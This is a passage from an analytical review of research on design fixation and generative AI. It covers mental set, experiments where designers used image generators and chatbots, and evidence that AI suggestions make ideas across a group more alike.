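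Each idea in the model is independent of the last one, but in SIAM each idea helps to cue the next, so real ideas should cluster more and cover less than the model's do. The model also keeps the problem fixed, so it can't show whether the volunteer changes her goal.

### Mental set and functional fixedness

People who have learned one method can also miss a simpler one. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes a 1942 experiment in which Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure out water with three jugs. With jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the second jug, then pouring off enough to fill the first once and the third twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several problems of this kind, Luchins asked for 20 units from jugs of 23, 49 and 3. Many people used the same method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3) and did not notice that 23 − 3 is enough.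 When he then set a problem that only the short method could solve, many called it impossible, although people who had not done the earlier problems solved it quickly.

This is a mental set, or *Einstellung* in German, in which a method that has worked before keeps people from considering another. Functional fixedness is the same kind of problem with objects. In Karl Duncker's candle problem, people need to use a box as a shelf for a candle. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* explains that seeing the box used as a container is thought to make this use harder to think of. The map in the corner of the open-day poster could have a similar effect. It shows visitors where to come, so the volunteer may not think of using it to show which beds need somebody to water them.

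Bilalić and colleagues studied how a mental set works in chess players. They gave experts a position with a famous five-move checkmate and a less familiar three-move one, and asked for the shortest mate. Half of the International Masters found the shorter mate, as did 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the weakest of the three groups. When the researchers moved one piece so that the famous mate no longer worked, every player found the short one. In a separate experiment, Candidate Masters said they were looking for a shorter mate, but eye tracking showed that they looked mostly at the squares that mattered for the one they had already found.

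The quality of the first idea matters too. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices. When the familiar move was good but not the best, 8 players in each group chose it. When it was a blunder, no expert chose it and most novices avoided it. A decent example should therefore hold people's attention more than an obviously bad one. Designers did copy bad examples such as the leaky cup, but it is easier to overlook a leak in a drawing than the loss of a queen in chess.

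### Starting points, hints and commitment

In research on numerical estimates, anchoring means starting from a number one has just seen and adjusting it, usually too little. The equivalent in design is to start from the example, change it until it seems acceptable and stop there. The result should then depend heavily on the example and on how soon the person is satisfied.

Evidence for this in design is thin. *Utilizing EEG to Explore Design Fixation during Creative Idea Generation* (Cao, Zhao and Guo, 2021) explains fixation in a related way, as a failure to suppress one's first intuitive solutions. The researchers showed 21 engineering students an example of a peanut sheller and recorded their brain activity while they thought of their own. The nine who copied most reused 60% of the example's features on average, against 26% for the other twelve. The ideas of these nine also covered fewer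 categories, and they spent less time thinking. This fits the idea that they stopped adjusting too soon, but there was no comparison group that hadn't seen the example, and people who were less interested in the task might both copy more and finish sooner.

People can also take an example as a hint about where to search. *Formulating or Fixating* describes how people build a picture of a task partly from their own actions and possibly from what they see others do, then use that picture to decide where to search. If examples work as hints, it should matter who chose them and why. Telling people that a computer picked the example at random should reduce copying, whereas blocking should be just as strong whatever they are told. The earlier experiments on instructions suggest that hints are not the whole explanation.

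People may also stick with an early idea because they have already put work into it. Someone who has spent an afternoon on a layout may keep it for that reason, even if she can see a better one. If this explanation is right, fixation should grow with the effort a person has put in. It can't explain why students drew more tails after looking at three strange animals for 90 seconds, because they had put no work into those animals. It is more plausible for the later stages of a real project.

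### What to expect from an AI draft

Most of the differences between an AI draft and a drawing in a fixation experiment should make fixation worse. The draft is complete, so it provides many cues that all belong to the same solution, and it gives every part a function. It is fluent and usually adequate, so it resembles the good chess move more than the blunder, and a volunteer who adjusts it will soon reach something acceptable. Because it is fitted to her request, she may also take it as evidence of what a poster for the garden should do. It also arrives before she has recalled what she could on her own, which is when reminders did harm in Wallner and Bäuml's experiments. Experiments that delay the AI's output can test this more directly.

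Her commitment to the draft should be weak at first, since it took her a few seconds to produce. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Timing Matters* that writers who used AI from the start felt less ownership of their ideas than those who thought for themselves first. But her commitment could grow as she corrects the date and chooses a shade of green.

These explanations also suggest different ways a draft could change her goal. Blocking could make her forget about the year-round helpers, at least temporarily, while a hint could lead her to think the open day matters more. Here too, the experiments used fixed tasks, so there is no direct evidence for either effect.

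The explanations differ most on whether she should ask for a second draft. That depends on whether the draft is another open-day poster or something quite different.

| Explanation | A similar second draft | A very different second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked memories | Harmful: strengthens the same ideas | Adds an idea, but competes with her own |
| SIAM | Little help: cues the same area | Helpful: opens a new area |
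| Mental set | Little help: attention stays put | Helpful if it draws her attention away from the first |
| Anchoring | Little help: nearly the same starting point | Helpful: a distant starting point |
| Hint | Harmful: seems to confirm the first | Helpful: shows that the task is open |
| Commitment | Little effect | Helpful only before she has put in much work |

The sampling model gives a rough estimate of the effect of blocking. After one draft makes one of ten initially equal families five times as strong, the user's own six ideas cover 4.2 families on average. If a similar second draft doubles that family's strength to ten, coverage falls to 3.5. If the second draft instead makes a different family five times as strong, coverage is 4.0. In this model, even a very different draft slightly narrows the range of ideas the user comes up with herself, though it also gives her a ready-made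 alternative. SIAM allows for a better outcome, because in that model a new cue can lead her to knowledge she would not have reached otherwise.

The egg experiment offers some indirect evidence about asking for an alternative. Ezzat and colleagues asked 60 students to send ideas by chat for ten minutes, and an experimenter replied to each idea. In one group, the reply was "search for another path" after a common idea and "continue in this path" after an uncommon one. That group averaged 6.8 uncommon ideas, compared with 4.7 in a group that got neutral replies, though the difference was only just significant. Students who got the opposite advice averaged 2.8.

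So asking people to look for different ideas can help, but in this experiment the person asking knew which ideas were common, and the students searched for new ones themselves. A user who asks an assistant for "another version" may not know which ideas are common, and leaves the AI to search for new ones.

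## Experiments with designers who use AI tools

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether AI-generated images make designers more or less fixated on an example. In their May 2023 avatar experiment, 60 people, few of whom had worked in the design industry, were shown a cute robot with 14 marked features. They then had 20 minutes to sketch as many different ideas as they could for a "kind, loving, caring, and intelligent" chatbot. Twenty people had only the example, twenty could also search Google Images, and twenty could also use Midjourney V4, which generated four pictures from each written prompt.

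### Resemblance to the example

People in the Midjourney group repeated more of the example's features than people with no aid. The published estimates of the effect, 0.32 for Midjourney and 0.27 for image search, look like fixation scores but aren't. They come from a probit model, which places each group on the scale of a normal distribution. To get an expected fixation score, one adds the effect to the estimate for people with no aid (−0.71) and converts the sum:

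expected fixation score = Φ(−0.71 + effect of the aid)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

| Aid | Effect (89% interval) | Expected score | Features out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24% | 3.3 |
| Image search | 0.27 (0.05 to 0.48) | 33% | 4.6 |
| Midjourney | 0.32 (0.11 to 0.54) | 35% | 4.9 |

According to the model, each interval has an 89% probability of containing the true effect. Both intervals are above zero, so each aid probably raised the score. But the two effects differ by only about a quarter of a feature, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues conclude that AI led to even more fixation than image search, but these results are too weak to support that. It is safer to say that people who looked at more pictures drew avatars closer to the example, whether the pictures came from Google or an AI.

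The experiment also can't show how much of this resemblance is copying, because all three groups saw the example and its features might have turned up anyway. Many cartoon robots have eyes, arms and legs, so someone who asks for a picture of a robot and sketches the result will repeat several of the 14 features even if she has forgotten the example. A fourth group that used Midjourney without seeing the example would have helped to show how often those features appear without it.

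### Number, variety and originality

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also report that the AI users had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than people with no aid, but these results are much less certain.

The Midjourney group drew 92 of the 277 sketches, about a third. The estimated effect of Midjourney is 19% fewer sketches than with no aid, but the interval runs from 48% fewer to 30% more. Image search had a clearer effect, at about 39% fewer. Adjusting for sketching time made the Midjourney estimate slightly positive. Midjourney users had to write prompts and wait for pictures, so any drop in their output probably came from having less time to sketch.

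Variety in this model is the number of clusters a person reached beyond the first. People using Midjourney reached an estimated 25% fewer of these clusters, with an interval from 52% fewer to 19% more. Drawing fewer sketches would explain part of that difference. With the number of sketches held constant, the estimate shrinks to 14% fewer, with an interval from 41% fewer to 26% more.

Originality fell from 0.86 to 0.83. A drop of some size is very likely (97% probability under the model), but this one means only that about two more of the other 59 participants had drawn something in the same cluster. Larger comparisons are needed to tell whether people who use the same AI end up with the same ideas.

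These results don't show that AI left the range of ideas intact either, because with 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a large loss of variety. It provides reasonable evidence for the first of the four claims about AI drafts, that people copy, if copying from the AI's own pictures counts. It provides very little evidence for or against the second, that the range of ideas shrinks.

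### From the prompt to the sketch

In the Midjourney group, 44% of the 468 images were humanoid robots similar to the example, and the prompts help to explain why. The 20 participants wrote 117 prompts, averaging three and a half words. Of these, 57% contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox", and 44% reused a word from the brief. The brief never mentioned a robot, so that word probably came from the example or from people's general idea of a chatbot. One participant started with "chatbot", then added words such as "intelligent" and "kind", and got much the same character each time.

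So some of the narrowing happened before the AI produced anything. If the garden volunteer asks for "a poster for our community garden", she too has left out how her garden's needs differ from those of other gardens.

The sketches also resembled the pictures that came just before them. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues scored each set of AI images for the example's 14 features and compared it with the next sketch. Across 82 sketches, the correlation was 0.56. People may have copied the images, and one participant said he would "kind of copy it and then tweak it". But someone who already wants to design a robot will both ask for robots and draw them, which would produce a correlation even without copying. To isolate the effect of the images, researchers would have to show some people pictures that did not come from their own prompts.

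Some participants moved away from the example but became fixated on the AI's images instead, which is called fixation displacement. One participant typed "goddess" into Midjourney and drew a woman's face, then drew two more that closely resembled both the first and Midjourney's images. These sketches share little with the example robot beyond eyes, ears and a mouth, so by the fixation score this participant was not fixated on the example.

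The evidence for displacement is qualitative. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues laid out the prompts, images and sketches in order and looked for resemblances, but they did not count how many participants showed the pattern. They also describe one participant who began with prompts such as "dragon", considered a robot based on Einstein and finished with an abstract design unlike any of these. Displacement can happen, but we don't know how often it does. A researcher could measure this by marking the features of each AI image, then counting how many reappear in the next sketch and how many appear in sketches by people who saw other images.

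This kind of measure would be more useful for AI drafts than the usual fixation score, because the first example the garden volunteer sees is the AI's poster, not one supplied by a researcher.

### Two experiments with design students

Lin and Xie (2026), in *Stimulating or constraining creativity?*, asked 41 second-year product design students in China to sketch chairs in three ten-minute sessions. In one session the students had no aid, in another they could search Baidu Images, and in another they used Doubao, an AI assistant that generates pictures from text. Three design experts rated the chairs without knowing which session they came from.

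The students drew an average of about 2.2 chairs with AI, 3.0 unaided and 2.9 with image search. On a five-point scale, the experts rated the variety of ideas 2.9 with AI, 3.4 unaided and 3.5 with image search. The originality ratings averaged 2.9 with AI, 3.2 unaided and 3.5 with image search. Image search scored significantly higher for originality than either of the other methods, but the difference between AI and unaided work was not significant, so the study does not establish that AI made the chairs less original than working alone. The chairs did not differ in level of detail.

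Lin and Xie say they rotated the order of the sessions. Yet they describe the unaided session as the first task, image search as the second and AI as the third, and their instructions for the second tell students to "continue brainstorming". They report no test of whether the order mattered. If every student used the AI last, they had already spent 20 minutes on the same problem and used up their easier ideas, which alone could explain a lower count. Tiredness is a less convincing explanation, because the image-search chairs did about as well as the unaided ones or better. If the order was rotated, students could still carry ideas from one session into the next.

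Even with perfect rotation, only the AI session would have begun with sample chairs. Just before it, students took a five-minute tutorial on writing prompts that included three samples, one of them a minimalist wooden chair with a curved back in a Scandinavian style. The earlier experiments on fixation suggest that such samples can themselves narrow what people draw. Students also had to fit prompting and waiting into their ten minutes, and 25 of the 41 had never used AI for design ideas. Lin and Xie did not measure fixation, so the lower ratings could come from copying the AI's chairs, from the samples, or from having less time to draw.

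A second experiment gave participants much more time and found a more mixed result. Lin (2026), in *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation*, asked 32 design students in Taiwan to invent a temple-inspired product for young people. Each student did this twice, for an hour each time, once alone and once with ChatGPT-4o and Midjourney v6. Half used the AI tools first. Three experts rated the notes, sketches and other material from each session on a five-point scale.

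| Criterion | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the problem | 2.94 | 4.64 |
| Breadth of approaches | 2.99 | 4.48 |
| Distinctive concept | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Comparing and justifying ideas | 3.26 | 4.25 |
| Innovation | 4.66 | 3.40 |
| Clear and feasible solution | 4.22 | 3.67 |

All six differences are statistically significant, and most are very large for this kind of research, so it is important to check what the experts were rating. In the AI sessions, they rated material that included ChatGPT's text and Midjourney's pictures. ChatGPT is good at stating a problem clearly and listing approaches to it, so high scores for these may reflect its writing rather than the students' thinking. The students had also learned a prompt template that asked for the target user, the objective and the context, and filling it in would by itself make the problem clearer. The experts could also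 easily tell the two conditions apart, because handwritten notes look nothing like ChatGPT's output.

The same concern applies to the lower score for innovation, because experts who recognize AI work may expect it to be unoriginal. But the AI work scored higher for having a distinctive concept, which also involves originality. Lin explains that the innovation rating stressed breakthrough potential and relevance to users or the market, while the other rating stressed how distinctive the student's concept was, but accepts that the two may overlap. The experts also rated one finished concept sheet from each session for form, material, color, pattern and style, and these ratings showed no reliable difference.

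Designers can describe a problem clearly and still be solving the wrong one. An assistant could help the garden volunteer describe the audience, message and format of an open-day poster in detail, and an expert would presumably give her a high score for clarity, even though the garden would still need people to water it in August. Lin's students all worked from the same brief, so the ratings can't show whether AI pulled anyone away from what they had wanted to make.

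### Evidence that AI reduces fixation

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, reached a very different conclusion about the early stage of design. They divided graphic design work into ideation, when people look for possible solutions, and implementation, when they turn one into a finished piece. In a laboratory experiment, they compared design majors with students of other subjects at the same university. They judged the work's creativity by its novelty, relevance and complexity, and recorded how long it took.

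Using AI during ideation made both groups' work much more creative and took only a little extra time. Hou and colleagues also analyzed videos of the participants and attribute the improvement to reduced fixation. They argue that people normally search close to what they already know, and that AI quickly shows them possibilities further from it. In Bauer College's *The Art of AI*, Jinghui Hou gives the example of a tiger with wings, which most people find hard to picture but an AI can draw easily.

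During implementation, the students of other subjects still produced more creative work with AI, but the design majors gained nothing and took 57% longer. The videos showed them making many more revisions. Hou and colleagues think that AI output doesn't fit well with trained designers' established ways of carrying out an idea. A field experiment with professional designers and a newer AI tool also found better ideation and slower implementation.

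This is good evidence that AI can improve early design work, particularly because the result held for professionals doing a realistic job. It is less direct evidence about copying, because a designer who sees an AI picture of a winged tiger may break from her own habits and then copy the picture. To detect that, researchers would need to compare her later designs with the AI's images as well as with her earlier work.

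*Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers' cognitive load* (2026) concludes that AI is most effective early on, while designers are generating ideas. When they were developing an idea, both AI and a curated set of images reduced their workload. AI did more for novelty and detail, while the curated images helped them resolve the design. A lower workload doesn't imply a wider search, though, and eye tracking showed that participants searched the pictures less with AI. They may have found what they needed sooner, or they may have settled sooner.

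### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single explanation can account for all of the disagreement.

| Study | Task | Main outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues | Chatbot avatars, 20 minutes | Features shared with an example | More resemblance |
| Lin and Xie | Chairs, 10 minutes | Number of ideas and expert ratings | Fewer and less varied ideas |
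| Lin | Temple-inspired product, 60 minutes | Expert ratings of the whole process | Clearer problem, less innovation |
| Hou and colleagues | Graphic design in two stages | Creativity and time | Better ideation, slower implementation for trained designers |

These results probably differ mostly because the studies measured different outcomes. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues measured resemblance to a picture that every participant had seen, while Hou and colleagues measured how creative the work was. The results are compatible, because an avatar can repeat five features of the example robot and still be more novel, relevant and complex than anything its designer would have drawn alone. The criterion matters even within Lin's single experiment, where AI raised one rating connected with originality and lowered another.

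AI also had more to contribute to some tasks than to others. The students already knew chairs from everyday use. A product based on temple culture requires knowledge that a student may lack, and a graphic design has to look good, so an AI that supplies facts or polished pictures should help more with those tasks. AI helps less in short sessions because writing prompts takes a large share of the time. This might explain some of the difference in results between Lin and Xie's ten-minute sessions and Lin's hour-long ones.

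Differences in expertise are harder to interpret because the studies define it differently. Lin and Xie describe their product design students as novices, while Hou and colleagues count design majors as experts. Both groups had some training in design, yet AI seemed to hurt the ideas of one and help those of the other. Expertise does explain part of the result within Hou and colleagues' experiment, where experts and non-experts did the same task.

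Midjourney V4 is long out of date, and faster tools should leave people more time to sketch, but it is less clear that better pictures would reduce copying. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suspect that the images' finish and detail encouraged copying, because earlier experiments had found that complete examples can cause fixation. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) argues that the models show a kind of fixation too. If so, asking for more pictures may produce similar ones. Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern with an older and a newer tool, so the version alone is unlikely to explain why the studies disagree.

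Prompting may matter more than the version. A third of the prompts in the avatar experiment contained neither words from the brief nor anything about robots, and the participant who began with dragons ended up far from the example. Lin's students had half an hour of training, and their work scored well for breadth. But none of these experiments randomly assigned people to different ways of prompting, so people who write adventurous prompts may already be more adventurous designers.

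Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, warns against combining these results into one effect, since they come from different tasks and measure different things. Ru proposes that AI might add new possibilities while making people less likely to develop ideas they already had. For example, the volunteer might discover the children's trail and plant stall in the AI's poster, and drop a half-formed idea about a watering rota. To test this, researchers would have to record people's notes or sketches before the AI produces anything, then see which ideas survive. They would also need a group without AI, because people abandon many early ideas anyway. None of the experiments in the table reports such a comparison.

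### Feeling supported

Participants often felt that AI helped them more than the ratings of their work suggest. Lin and Xie's students gave AI 5.5 out of 7 for helping them explore ideas and working unaided 4.7, even though the experts found their AI-assisted chairs less varied. The students also found AI the easiest method to use and felt more immersed with it than when working unaided. Lin's students reported that AI helped them understand the task, develop ideas and enjoy the work, but the experts saw no improvement in their finished concept sheets.

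When Lin and Xie asked the 41 students which method they preferred, 27 chose working unaided, 8 chose image search and 6 chose AI. Some said they had changed their ideas to fit the AI's suggestions, which made them feel less in control. Others complained that the suggestions were mostly about how a chair looked, with little on seat height, armrests or comfort. When working unaided, they had thought about the chairs their families used and how easy those chairs were to clean.

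These comments are the closest the experiments come to showing goal narrowing. Comfort and easy cleaning are requirements, and attractive pictures could make students overlook them. But the comments come from interviews that lasted about five minutes, and Lin and Xie did not check which requirements appeared in the sketches. The students also remembered these requirements afterwards, so they had not given them up.

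In *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation* (Krajcer, Schut and colleagues, 2026), 35 students of user experience design produced 214 concepts with and without ChatGPT. ChatGPT made the work faster and more convenient, but the students seemed less engaged in it. Lin and Xie's students, by contrast, reported greater immersion. The tools may explain the difference, since Doubao gave its users pictures to look at and sketch from, while ChatGPT can supply an idea already put into words. It makes sense to ask separately whether a tool feels easy, holds people's attention and improves their work.

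A satisfied user might also have less reason to look for alternatives. Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, writes that people are reluctant to challenge a good first output from an AI, and cites an experiment by Medeiros, Cropley and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Co-Creativity*. In that experiment, people read a list of words that supposedly came from either a human or ChatGPT, then took the Divergent Association Task, which asks for words as different from one another as possible. The experiment didn't test Mikeda's claim, because people weren't given a first output to accept or challenge.

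The lists made almost no difference to people's scores, except that an uncreative list lowered them when people believed it had come from ChatGPT. This result doesn't fit Mikeda's claim well, because the claim is about good first outputs. The claim may still be right, and the chess players who settled for a good move when a better one was available give it some indirect support. To test it properly, researchers would have to give people AI drafts of different quality and record how often they ask for something else.

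## Comparing the ideas of many people who use the same AI

A group's ideas can become more alike even while each member explores more. Suppose there are six types of poster for a community garden, A to F, and three volunteers work separately. One explores A and B, another C and D, and the third E and F. If all three instead work from the same AI assistant's suggestions of A, B and C, each volunteer explores three types rather than two, but the group explores only three rather than six.

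group coverage = sum of individual coverages − repeats

alone: 2 + 2 + 2 − 0 = 6

with AI: 3 + 3 + 3 − 6 = 3

The AI broadened each volunteer's thinking but narrowed the range of posters across the group. The students who listed uses for an umbrella with Google's help showed the same pattern. So the second of the four claims, that the range of ideas shrinks, can be true of the group even when it is false for each person. Whether the group's loss matters depends on the purpose. A garden that needs one good poster loses nothing if a garden in another county has a similar one, but a company that collects ideas from 50 employees loses much of the benefit if those ideas are similar.

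### Stories and toys

The best-known experiment on this is by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third of the writers worked without AI. Some of the others could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Of the writers who could use AI, 88% asked for at least one idea. They couldn't paste the AI's text into their stories.

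A separate group of 600 readers rated the stories without knowing that some writers had used AI. When writers could get up to five AI ideas, readers rated their stories 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than unaided stories. "Useful" meant suitable for young readers and likely to make a publishable book. The gains from a single idea were smaller.

Doshi and Hauser then used embeddings to measure how similar each story was to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with unaided writers, similarity was 0.87 points higher among writers offered one AI idea and 0.72 points higher among those offered five. These increases equal 11% and 9% of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories, which does not mean that the stories became about a tenth more alike. The shift was small but unlikely to be due to chance.

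Readers could find the stories more novel even as the stories became more alike, because each reader saw only six, drawn at random from all the groups, and so had little chance of noticing a recurring plot. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but the stories as a whole become less varied. The most creative writers, as measured by the Divergent Association Task, gained almost nothing from the AI's ideas, so they have less reason to use them.

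Writers in the experiment pressed a button that sent GPT-4 a fixed prompt, so everyone writing about the sea made the same request. This probably increased the similarity. People who write their own prompts could get more varied ideas, though they don't always.

In experiments published in 2024, Lee and Chung asked people to think of gifts, toys and new uses for household items. Some used ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5), while others searched the web or had no help. Evaluators found the ChatGPT users' ideas more creative. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalyzed the results in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025) and found that these ideas were also less varied as a set.

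ChatGPT users had significantly less varied ideas in 37 of 45 comparisons across five experiments. The clearest example, though an extreme one, was a toy made from a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, a summary from the research center where Meincke and Terwiesch work, 94% of the ChatGPT users' ideas overlapped, and nine people independently called their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people working without AI were all different. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity* reports that one experiment showed no clear drop in variety, perhaps because the task left little room for it. It also reports that participants often wrote similar prompts, so some of the overlap came from the users.

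Some of these people may have done little more than pass on ChatGPT's answer. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"*, reproduced Lee and Chung's results and found that ChatGPT users in one of the experiments didn't have more creative ideas when they spent longer on the task (r = −0.08). Lee and Chung had also found that ChatGPT's ideas got similar ratings whether or not people modified them. If nine people each typed in the first name they received, the nine castles show that ChatGPT repeats itself, but not that anyone tried to think of another toy and failed.

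### The size of the loss

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People using AI produced somewhat more creative work than people without it (Hedges' g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86, 95% confidence interval −1.33 to −0.40). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

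The figure for diversity comes from only six comparisons in four of the 28 studies, with 1,017 participants. Two of the comparisons are from Doshi and Hauser's experiment and presumably share the same group of unaided writers. Another is from a study of short stories by people and 60 language models, which seems to have compared human stories with AI stories rather than stories written with and without AI help. The six results also differ widely, and leaving out the most extreme one reduces the effect to −0.66.

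The diversity figure also depends on which experiments it includes. Holzner and colleagues used Lee and Chung's experiments to estimate the effect on creativity, but their diversity figure leaves out both the overlapping toys and the main experiment in which AI made a group's ideas more varied. The meta-analysis therefore makes it more likely that AI usually reduces diversity in tasks like these, but −0.86 is not a reliable estimate of how much.

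A larger comparison of product ideas also measured whether people wanted the products. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), which a management journal accepted in July 2026, used 200 ideas from a course in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Fifty business students had proposed products for college students that would cost $50 or less. The researchers then got 200 ideas for the same brief from GPT-4 and asked young Americans how likely they were to buy each product.

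The average purchase probability was 40% for the students' ideas, 46% for GPT-4's, and 49% for GPT-4's when the prompt included six successful ideas from earlier courses. Of the 40 most popular ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. But the average similarity between two ideas was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 for GPT-4, or 0.43 when GPT-4 had seen the six examples. That last difference is tiny, but it is in the direction you would expect from experiments with human designers.

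Similarity scores depend on wording, so Terwiesch and colleagues had an AI rephrase all 400 ideas in the same style. After that, 80% to 90% of the gap remained. But Deng and colleagues found that the gap between people and AI was two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as when measured by comparing categories. Both results could be right. Rephrasing removes differences of style, but if an AI gives every product a companion app, the app will remain after rephrasing and still raise the similarity score.

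The missing variety was not always a great loss, because the further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy the product on average. The students and GPT-4 also produced the same number of ideas above the median for both novelty and purchase intent. A company that only wants popular products might therefore reasonably accept a narrower set of ideas. A company that hopes for something unusual has more reason to worry, although the students' unusual ideas were often unpopular.

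Each of these ideas combined a need with a solution, so the study has some relevance to goals. The students' ideas scored 0.77 for diversity. GPT-4o's ideas scored 0.74 when it was given students' ideas and had to find different solutions to the same problems, and 0.68 when it chose both the need and the solution. Some of the sameness may therefore come from the needs that an AI chooses. The garden volunteer leaves this choice to the AI when she asks for a poster without mentioning the shortage of helpers.

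However, GPT-4o did just as well (0.76) when it wrote from the point of view of a different imaginary person each time, such as a nursing student who works nights. The benefit may therefore come from any varied starting point, rather than from human needs in particular. No people worked with AI in this study, so it can show what users are likely to receive but not what they would do with it.

### When AI ideas make a group more varied

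Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found the opposite effect in a larger experiment. Their 844 volunteers submitted 3,414 creative uses for a tire, a pair of trousers, a shoe, a table or a bottle. Before each answer, participants ranked example ideas by creativity. In the control condition, all the examples came from other people. In the other conditions, a few or many came from GPT-3.5, either labeled as AI-generated or unlabeled.

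The human examples were the most recent answers from earlier participants in the same condition, so ideas passed from person to person in chains of 20. The researchers could therefore see whether a group's ideas became more or less similar over time.

Participants who saw many AI examples produced a more varied set of ideas than those who saw only human examples. The difference, measured by Cliff's delta (which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no difference), was 0.31 when the examples were labeled and 0.26 when they weren't. Seeing only a few AI examples had little or no effect. The ideas were no more creative in any condition, as scored by a model trained to predict human ratings of originality.

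In the control condition, ideas became more alike as each chain went on, because people kept responding to each other's answers. This did not happen in the condition with many AI examples. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI's ideas partly counteracted this convergence by introducing ideas from outside the group.

This is good evidence that AI doesn't always homogenize a group, and its sample is larger than the story experiment's. But Doshi and Hauser compared AI users with people who worked alone, whereas everyone in this experiment saw other people's ideas. In the three-volunteer example, people who work alone cover six families, and an AI that suggests A, B and C to all of them reduces that total. If the volunteers have spent a week looking at each other's posters, they may all be stuck on A and B, and the same AI would add C.

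Participants also encountered ideas differently from someone who asks for a first draft. They read a list of short ideas that weren't written for them, then had to write their own. A first draft answers the user's own request and is nearly finished, so the user could simply accept it. Drafts are therefore more like the help that ChatGPT users got in the toy experiments. Ashkinaze and colleagues draw a similar distinction between passive exposure and active use, and point out that far more people may encounter AI text in passing than ask for it.

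### Why models repeat themselves

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, or piece of a word, based on the text so far. According to Deng and colleagues, this leads to similar ideas because training combines the writing of millions of people into one set of probabilities, which every user then draws from. Later training pushes the model further towards answers that people in general prefer. People, however, have different experiences to draw on, which Deng and colleagues call knowledge partitioning. A birdwatcher asked for a fitness product might suggest an app that plans hikes around bird migration, while a software engineer who likes sitting down might suggest a game.

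This means that a group can be diverse even if every member is repetitive. Imagine ten gardeners and ten kinds of poster. Each gardener has a different favorite, which she draws 80% of the time, and she divides the other 20% equally among the other nine kinds. The chance that two posters are of the same kind is then

same gardener: 0.8² + 9 × 0.022² = 0.64

different gardeners: 2 × 0.8 × 0.022 + 8 × 0.022² = 0.04

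Now suppose the gardeners all use an AI that is exactly as repetitive as each of them and produces one kind of poster 80% of the time. The chance that two gardeners get the same kind of poster rises from 4% to 64%, because the most common kind is now the same for all of them.

To test this, Deng and colleagues asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, one at a time, and asked GPT-4o for ten in each of 99 separate conversations. They assigned each idea three of 28 categories: one for the area of fitness, one for the psychological need and one for the form of the product. To measure how varied the starting points were, they counted the different categories in the first ideas of ten people or ten conversations. To measure fixation, they calculated how many new categories each further idea added on average, out of a possible three. They later repeated the tests with newer models.

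| Source of ideas | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per further idea | With an ordinary persona | With chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.3 | 1.02 | – | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.1 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.2 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.41 |

People and GPT-4o added new categories at almost exactly the same rate, so Deng and colleagues conclude that models fixate on their own early ideas much as people do. Each idea a model generates becomes part of the text that influences its next one. If the first product is a smart device that tracks progress, later products are more likely to track progress too.

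Any long list of ideas will start to repeat categories, so a rate of one new category per idea doesn't prove fixation. A better test compares ten ideas from one source with the first ideas from ten separate sources. One person's ten ideas cover about 12 categories (three for the first idea, plus nine times 1.02), a fairly modest narrowing from the 14.3 covered by the first ideas of ten different people. Ten ideas from one conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol also cover about 12 categories, but the first ideas from ten conversations cover only 4.2, compared with three for ten copies of a single idea.

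A model repeats itself far more between conversations than within one. Terwiesch and colleagues found the same with GPT-4o, whose ideas scored 0.68 for diversity when it produced them in batches of 100 and 0.45 when each came from a new conversation. Within a conversation, the model's earlier ideas are part of its input, so it can produce something different. Each new conversation starts from the same point, without those ideas. This matters for first drafts in particular because if a hundred gardens each accept the first poster they get, their posters will vary less than a hundred posters made in one conversation.

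Raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes it choose words more randomly, doesn't solve this. When Deng and colleagues raised it from 1 to 1.5, the number of different combinations of categories rose only from 89 to 97, compared with 209 for people. At a temperature of 2, the text was often gibberish.

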